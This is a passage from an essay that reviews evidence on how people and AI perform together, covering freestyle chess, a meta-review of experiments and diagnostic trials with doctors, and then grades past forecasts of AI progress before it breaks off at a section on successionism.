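IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. Each player could consult a computer and had an hour for each game. The match ended 3–3.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four chess programs. They finished ahead of the powerful chess machine Hydra, and in the final they beat a team of a grandmaster, a stronger colleague and their computers by 2½ to 1½. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000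 points higher than theirs. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in 317 ordinary games (1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)) per game).

Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they were skilled at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer. The result is some evidence that people can improve on the machine alone, though it comes from one tournament with a four-game final. It also suggests that the amateurs' contribution had little to do with knowing chess. They chose what to analyse and compared the programs' answers, and programs might learn to do that too. In 2017 an unaided program won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-computer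 team came third.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Its players have days to consider a move, and its international federation lets them use computers. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, draws made up 26 per cent of games in the first world championship final (1950–53), 44 per cent in the final that began in 1994 and 93 per cent in the one that began in 2017. The proportion fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd final, but only because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. The other sixteen players had at most four decisive results in their 120 games against one another. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) reports that around 98 per cent of games are draws in many tournaments, and describes a trial of a scoring system that ranks some draws above others.

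In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won that 32nd final, describes how people used to improve on their programs' play. In one game, a standard book recommended castling, and the programs of the time also favoured it because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw despite the extra pawn. He moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, which lay too far ahead for the programs to calculate. Newer programs based on neural networks have removed most such chances. In the world final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn and still only drew. One of his few wins there followed an opponent's clerical error.

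These draws show that whatever the players still add is rarely enough to win a game. They do not prove that people add nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two teams that never blunder will draw whatever the people contribute. An organiser could find out more by secretly entering unaided programs and comparing their results. Chess also gives people no chance to contribute by choosing the goal, because the rules fix it.

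### A hundred experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 results. The review compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 74 per cent of unaided people, but only about 41 per cent of results from the better of the two.

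The results varied widely by task, which the overall averages don't show. When people had to decide between fixed options, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, it scored 0.19 higher. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs a human idea followed by a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

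Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, a program was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the program. On the reviews, they scored only 55 per cent alone and 69 with the program, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. If they overruled it on 20 reviews in every 100, the four-point loss means it was wrong on eight of those and right on twelve. Its error rate on those reviews would then have been 40 per cent, well above its usual 27 per cent but still below the 50 per cent above which overruling it would have helped.

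Vaccaro and colleagues infer that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust a machine. If they are right, then as AI improves, fewer tasks will be like classifying birds, where people improved on the AI's results, and more will be like detecting fake hotel reviews, where people made them worse. On average, it made no significant difference whether the program explained its answers or stated its confidence, though designers had hoped both would help.

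Two limitations of the review leave room for people to add more than it found. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI advised and a person decided, so other ways of dividing the work have had little testing. Three experiments assigned each part of the task in advance to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it, and found a small average gain that could easily be due to chance. The review also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where Engelbart would have expected his system to be most useful.

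### Doctors with AI

Most of these experiments came before today's language models, but researchers have since run many trials with doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) found that access to a model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, and that the model alone did better than doctors with or without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

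A later trial focused more on how doctor and machine should work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested an AI system that synthesized its own opinion and the doctor's. The 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Everett and colleagues report 85 per cent accuracy when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. Kasparov's point about process therefore seems to apply to medicine, at least for the gain over the doctor alone. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, the collaboration did not prove better than the AI alone. The same was true of an earlier trial on managing patients' care, where doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer.

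Many trials can't be used to answer this question. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted care with usual care, which measures only what people gain from using AI. That gain can be very large for beginners. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The students with a model could have achieved this just by copying its answer.

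A study of 46 dermatology physicians shows in more detail how a person working with AI can fall short. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had each doctor answer 16 questions, then showed them an AI program's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

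The study's counts imply that the program alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, while the doctors finished with 608 right, 36 fewer. The doctors kept a right answer against the program's wrong advice 31 times. But they ended up with a wrong answer 61 times although the program had shown them the right one, and six other times they abandoned a right answer that the program shared. Those 67 losses minus the 31 gains account for the whole difference.

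The sources helped the doctors but also misled them. When the program was right and the doctor wrong, the doctor adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34 per cent if none did. When the program was wrong and the doctor right, the doctor rejected its answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These last samples are small, but they suggest that citations can make a wrong answer harder to reject. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

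The table compares four of these results, in percentages. The figure for AI alone in general diagnosis is approximate.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| General diagnosis, 2024 | 74 | about 90 | 76 | +2 | about −14 |
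| Dermatology questions, 2026 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 82.6 | +11.8 | −4.9 |

### Different mistakes

A weaker partner can still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors real questions of the kind general practitioners send to specialists. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI access improved their plans, but doctors who used AI still scored below the leading models alone. They typically exchanged about two messages with the model and often left out good recommendations it gave them.

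If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model as they used it. So the doctors knew things that the model had missed. But the scoring probably exaggerates the model's lead, because it counts an action as missing unless the plan states it, and a busy doctor may not write down that the patient should come back if the symptoms get worse. Combining two lists also suits a test in which most of the severe errors are omissions. It would work less well for a choice between two treatments that a patient can't have together.

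Forecasting offers another way to use a weaker partner, because numerical estimates can be averaged without anyone overruling anyone. Suppose a machine's forecasts of a town's weekly hospital admissions typically miss by 10 patients and an experienced manager's miss by 20. If their errors are unrelated, the best average gives the machine 80 per cent of the weight and the manager 20, and typically misses by about 9. Some weight on the manager's forecast helps whenever

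correlation between their errors < machine's typical error / manager's typical error.

Here the limit is 0.5. If the manager's errors were five times the machine's, the limit would be 0.2, and even with unrelated errors the average would still miss by about 9.8. As the machine improves, the manager's contribution shrinks without disappearing, and it may eventually be worth less than her salary. Her errors must also stay different from the machine's. If she reads its forecast first, she may repeat its mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that doctors can also influence the AI they consult.

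Another machine can also give a second opinion whose mistakes differ from the first machine's. Wu and colleagues had AI models review and combine one another's plans. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models checking their own work, but the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. To stay in the process as a second opinion, a person therefore has to be better than a second model, which is cheaper and always available.

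### Does relying on AI weaken skill?

People need skills to overrule a machine wisely, and they may lose those skills by relying on it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A fall of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors, is worrying. But the study did not assign patients at random, so changes in who was examined, or in how busy the doctors were, could explain part of it.

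The evidence from essay writing is weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not accurately quote from an essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. Less brain activity during a task does not prove lasting harm, since anyone who uses a calculator also does less mental arithmetic. The failure to quote is more telling, because it suggests that the writers had absorbed little of their own essays.

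Whether AI weakens a skill depends greatly on what it does for the learner. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A second version gave teacher-prepared hints instead of full answers. Its users did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 physics students at Harvard learned over twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class with active exercises. The trial covered only two lessons, so it does not show whether the advantage lasts.

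These findings give some support to a narrow version of McLuhan's claim about numbness, that people can lose a skill they hand over. They also show that a machine can teach the skill instead. A hospital could have doctors record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which would exercise their judgement and show whether it was getting worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors were slightly less accurate when they gave their opinion first, so this practice may make care somewhat worse for today's patients.

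### What people still contribute

People may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to programming in 2026. The misjudgement still matters, because someone who can't tell whether a tool helps overall will probably struggle to know when to overrule it.

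People contribute most clearly when they know something the machine doesn't. Experiments tend to miss this because they give both the same written case. A family doctor may know that a patient always plays down his pain, or notice that he has lost weight since the spring. This advantage isn't permanent, since a clinic could give an AI system the patient's records and a camera. Doctors also carry out physical procedures, and Epocrates, reporting on an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, says these will keep clinicians involved regardless. The article argues that, in five basic cognitive tasks, AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors working alone or with AI under their control.

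Software can already check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A human referee then adds little to the certainty that the proof is correct. People can still decide which theorems are worth proving and say whether a proof has helped them understand anything. Similarly, automatic tests can show that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to say whether the specification describes what the users want.

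The override arithmetic does not apply to choices of this kind, because it assumes there is a right answer and that someone can count how often each party finds it. Suppose an operation would probably give a patient another year of life but leave him unable to speak. A machine may predict both outcomes better than any surgeon, and may even predict his choice. The operation still requires his consent, because whether the year is worth the loss depends on what he values. It does not depend on what the surgeon values, so if the machine's predictions are better than hers, the patient has good reason to want them without her corrections.

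## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Licklider's range for the length of the interim was too wide to test, but he and others also made forecasts with dates, and many of those dates have passed.

Turing predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines would be able to converse competently for a short time within about fifty years. Moravec expected in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that home computers would equal the brain's processing power before 2030. He later described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how his estimates had changed since the 1970s. The table compares their forecasts with those of Licklider, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

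| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Average questioners will have at most a 70 per cent chance of spotting the machine after five minutes | About 2000 | True by 2025 |
| Turing, 1950 | People will speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | 2000 | Missed; people still argue about it |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine will stand a chance with no questions barred | 2052 at the earliest | Not yet due |
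| Air Force study group, cited by Licklider, 1960 | Machines alone will do much thinking of military significance | Not before 1980 | Right as an earliest date, much too early as a date of arrival |
| Licklider, 1960 | Networked "thinking centers" | 1970–75 | Largely right |
| Licklider, 1960 | Computers will recognise about 2,000 spoken words | 1965 | Decades late |
| Licklider, 1960 | Most technical literature will stay in books, outside computer memory | None | Wrong |
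| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | True early, in the 2010s |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion instructions a second in a home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly true, with a graphics card |
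| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test | By 2029 | True for five minutes, unsettled for longer tests |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity, when machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence | 2045 | Not yet due |

### Five minutes of conversation

In Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. If an average questioner is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine wins three games in ten.

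Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran this three-party version in 2025. Their questioners talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to play a young person who knew internet slang, questioners took it for the human in 73 per cent of games. Without that role it won 36 per cent, still above Turing's 30. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns its user's remarks back into questions, won 23 per cent. Turing's forecast came true, perhaps 25 years late, but his standard was rather low, since even ELIZA came within seven points of it.

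Turing also estimated that the game would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 165,000 digits, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more than 10⁹ on its disk, so he was too cautious about hardware. But he greatly underestimated how much storage the task would take, at least with today's methods. The other model that did well in the trial, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion numerical settings. At 16 binary digits each, they fill about 6,500 times the space Turing allowed.

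In a BBC discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said at least a hundred years. This need not contradict his 1950 forecast, which assumed an average questioner with five minutes, who is much easier to fool than an expert with unlimited time. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 involves a test of intermediate difficulty. Under the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours, so the San Diego trial doesn't settle whether his forecast is right.

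### Licklider's mixed record

Licklider's forecasts about computer networks were largely accurate. The first computers on ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, exchanged messages in 1969. He had an advantage over other forecasters because he had run the programme that led to ARPANET and could fund the work, though he still had to be right that such a network was possible.

His forecast about books was poor because he based it on 1960 storage prices. A disk now holds a billion bits for less than a cent. Most of the other forecasters in the table made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon.

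In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) reread Licklider's paper with hindsight. He thinks Licklider was right to expect a long period in which computers would assist human thought. He counts the shared drawing surface as a major misprediction, because people ended up working alone with a keyboard and mouse. In his view, Licklider expected this because he was used to pencil and paper and imagined that computers would copy them.

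Karpathy also says that speech recognition took 62 years instead of the five Licklider allowed. He is counting to 2022, when he judges the software became good enough for casual use, though he writes that even then it got confused and could not handle several speakers well. Licklider asked for a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Moravec reports that in 1992 Sphinx II, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, could follow arbitrary speakers of English using several thousand words, so by Licklider's standard the forecast was about 27 years late.

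### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's estimate begins with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

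1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second.

Moravec estimates the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He takes the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates that the whole brain performs at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least secure. Moravec scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. For his 1988 book he had scaled by the number of neurons and got a tenth of his later estimate. With his 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, that method gives only a hundredth of it. He also describes the retina as less than a centimetre square, whereas anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres.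 With that area and the half-millimetre thickness he gives, the brain would be only about 2,700 times as large as the retina and would need 2.7 million MIPS.

Moravec uses chess to check his figure for the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too, so the check gives his figure little support.

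Fortunately for Moravec, large errors in the estimate make only a modest difference to the date. If computers double in power every 18 months, overestimating the brain by a factor of 37 postpones the forecast by less than eight years. In 1998 a single AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to run on. It needed 200,000 times as much, which is 17.6 doublings:

- at one doubling a year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, it would get there in about 2015;
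- at one every 18 months, in 2024;
- at one every two years, in 2033.

His date of "before 2030" therefore left room for a slowdown, even though he thought the pace might increase.

Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. In early 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $2,000 (about $1,000 in 1998 money), that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The card reaches that speed only when it can perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and an ordinary processor is still roughly a hundred times slower. Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times as much as the card has. He also expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing ordinary transistors, but manufacturers kept shrinking transistors and ran more of them in parallel.

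### What the hardware was supposed to bring

Moravec's 1998 paper assumes that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. He cites the field's history as evidence. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as machines got cheaper, and progress was slow. Their computing power then doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

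Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, held the opposite view. McCarthy thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas, a shortfall he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In an exchange that accompanies the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? In Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec argues that McCarthy and others went wrong by copying only the conscious surface of human thought, when most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computation and knowledge.

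Later events mostly supported Moravec over McCarthy. Moravec predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines in use, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. Companies now make language models in much this way. But new ideas about how to train and arrange neural networks mattered too, and his calculation leaves out the examples themselves. Karpathy points out that today's language models were impossible in 1960 partly because trillions of words of digital text did not exist. A home computer can now match Moravec's figure for the brain's speed, but it cannot do housework or learn language by itself. It can run a modest language model that somebody else has trained.

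Moravec's earlier forecast was much too optimistic. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1978, suggested that machines could reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", given a large national effort that never came. By the late 1990s others were also comparing estimates of the brain's processing power with trends in hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used this comparison to make a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

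### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet

A table of famous forecasts is a poor sample because people remember the interesting writers. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range.

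The forecast dates differed widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts Armstrong and Sotala attribute to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

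The paper's best-known conclusion was that experts forecast no better than anyone else, or at least that nobody could tell their forecasts apart. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding meant. The correction removes the evidence that expertise is useless here, but it does not show that expertise helps, and the forecasts still disagree widely.

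Even reducing a forecast to one year requires judgement. Someone who says AI will come "within about 100 years" may expect it much sooner than someone who says "in about 100 years". AI Impacts (2015) therefore recorded, where it could, both the latest date at which a forecaster still thought AI unlikely and the earliest date at which they thought it likely.

People who publish forecasts may also be unusually optimistic. In the 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey covered far more people than are known to have made public forecasts before 1980, but it is only one entry in the collection of 95 forecasts.

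### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of his predictions have come true. His business partner Peter Diamandis breaks this down as 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct", or out by a year or two, from a total of 147. The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support and found 4 correct out of 59, or 7 per cent. Including three more that he thought arguable raised the score to 7 out of 62. The difference in the number of predictions counted can hardly explain such a gap.

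Most of it must come from leniency. Luu marks each prediction as written, so a technology that arrives late, or works only in a laboratory, counts as a miss. Luu gives Kurzweil credit for predicting in 1999 that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, but thinks it was a safe bet because their use was already growing. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He assumed that life expectancy was already rising by "almost a half a year every year", but Luu finds that the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

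Armstrong organised two other gradings by volunteers, which Karnofsky summarises in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Volunteers marked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. Those for 2019 did much worse, with 52 per cent of the marks flatly "false" and 12 per cent "true".

Luu objects that those percentages count marks rather than predictions, and the volunteers had not all marked the same ones. When he averages the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105, or 3 per cent, come out as "true". But averaging also reduces the number of clear failures, because a prediction that half the markers call true and half call false averages to "cannot decide". Only 32 predictions, or 30 per cent, come out as "false", so the 3 per cent figure on its own makes the record look worse than it was. By either method, Kurzweil did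 far worse than he claims, and worse at twenty years than at ten.

### "Fine", or hopeless?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, wanted to know whether anyone can make useful predictions about technology more than thirty years ahead. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their science fiction rather than for making correct predictions. The firm Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions in it. The last column of the table counts every ambiguous prediction and near miss as a failure.

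| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving those out | Right, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He wrongly predicted that cars would hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky is impressed by Asimov, a little less so by Clarke, and not at all by Heinlein, who got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. He concludes that the three did about as well as thoughtful people usually do at something they haven't practised.

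Luu thinks Karnofsky is too generous. He would count near misses as misses, though he admits that the three novelists would still beat the professional futurists he marked himself. His stronger complaint is that some predictions are too vague to mark. Arb marked as clearly right a prediction that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have marked it at all, since nothing could have shown it to be wrong. Marking can also be too strict. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, in 1961.

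Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, which is fair enough, but he chose the more successful forecasters from memory, a weakness that Karnofsky tried to avoid. These forecasters include the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 4½ out of 9 on forecasts mostly five to ten years ahead, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who predicted in memos that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. Luu believes they did well because they knew their subject in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but his sample can't establish it, because he already knew these people had been right when he chose them.

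These percentages mean little without a measure of how hard the predictions were. Anyone can score 90 per cent by predicting that wars will continue and nobody will travel in time, and some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that easy. The percentages also don't show whether forecasters knew how uncertain they were. *The Year 2000*, a celebrated 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was right about 45 per cent of the time. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 per cent confident, which would make them much worse forecasters than people who had the same score but expected to be right only about 45 per cent of the time.

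Karnofsky argues only that, if forecasts of this kind are right even a third or half of the time, people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He adds that today's forecasters work much harder than earlier ones and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is no better than the numbers behind it. One report that Karnofsky relies on compares the computation needed for such AI with the falling price of computing, much as Moravec did. According to Luu, the report's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 per cent if computers stop improving to 88 per cent if computation becomes free, and its authors had no specialist knowledge of how fast prices would fall. Luu is right that this leaves the date very uncertain. But even a 34 per cent chance of something so important is high, so Karnofsky's conclusion still holds if the rest of the model is sound, which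 Luu also doubts.

### The kind of machine and the order of tasks

A forecast can be right about a machine but decades off about when it will arrive. Dates aside, the advocates of extending human thought accurately predicted much about how people would use computers. Licklider and Engelbart expected people to work with computers directly, see and change things on a screen, and share computers over networks. At the time, most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results.

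The writers who expected machines to rival us were more accurate about how the machines would work. In 1950 Turing described computers that would observe the results of their own behaviour and change their own programs, which he considered a possibility "of the near future". Samuel's draughts program did something similar by the end of the 1950s. Licklider found the AI of his day encouraging, but the programs he cited mostly followed hand-coded rules of logic, an approach Karpathy calls a dead end.

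Both groups also predicted which human tasks machines would take over first. Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and proving theorems were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He thought people were best at what had long mattered for survival, so machines would reach those abilities last, in about another fifty years.

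He was right that machines would master chess and that hands would be hard to replace. But conversation is one of the oldest human skills, and programs could hold a five-minute conversation before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. This is probably because people had left an enormous written record for machines to learn from, but almost no record of the forces their fingers apply when they pick up a cup. A skill's age seems to matter less than how many examples of it a machine can get.

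Licklider's division of work between people and computers has held up less well. He correctly expected computers to do calculations and draw graphs, but he gave them only a secondary role in diagnosis, and programs now outscore doctors on many written cases. His view that people would set the goals has held up better, though it was as much a recommendation as a forecast.

### Would a ruler have done as well?

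For chess, the comparisons with organs, brains and evolution added almost nothing to what someone could have learned by extending a line on a graph. By Moravec's account, the ratings of the best programs rose steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. If the rise was as even as he says, someone who extended the line in 1976 would have expected a program to reach Kasparov's rating of 2,800 in about 1999. In 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted a computer champion by 2000, but extending the line would have given much the same date.

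A more recent trend has been harder to extrapolate. In March 2025, METR measured the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. The best system managed tasks of about 50 minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend by 18 months gives about five hours for September 2026. In METR's later tests, the best systems passed that length well before then, so the extrapolation was too low.

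Trends also can't be used to predict things nobody is measuring. In 1960 there was hardly any interactive computing to plot, so Licklider could not have found his thinking centers that way. He found them by asking what slowed down his own work. Moravec did extend a trend, and he used a comparison with the brain to decide how far along it to look. Without some target, a graph of computer speeds shows only that computers will be faster. But the target he chose was processing power, and reaching it did not bring the humanlike robot.

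Surveys of specialists have also erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the year by which AI researchers gave a milestone an even chance with the year it happened. The researchers expected AI to transcribe accented speech as well as a human, and to build a three-dimensional model of a scene from video, by 2026. Asterisk dates the first to 2022 and the second to 2021. Karpathy also dates transcription software good enough for casual use from 2022. But the researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as people do by 2022, and Asterisk judged that it had not yet done so.

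Forecasts for human-level AI vary far more, and forecasters in 2026 still disagreed by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 per cent chance at 2060. The 2023 survey asked other researchers when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the change in wording seems to have moved the answer by 69 years.

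## Would it be good for machines to succeed humanity?

Even a perfect forecast of when machines could take over every human occupation would not settle whether to welcome it. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for suitable machines to replace humanity. Butler toyed with this idea in 1863, when he wrote that machines would be free of avarice and shame. Its modern defenders, mostly engineers and entrepreneurs, are serious about it.

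### Machines as children

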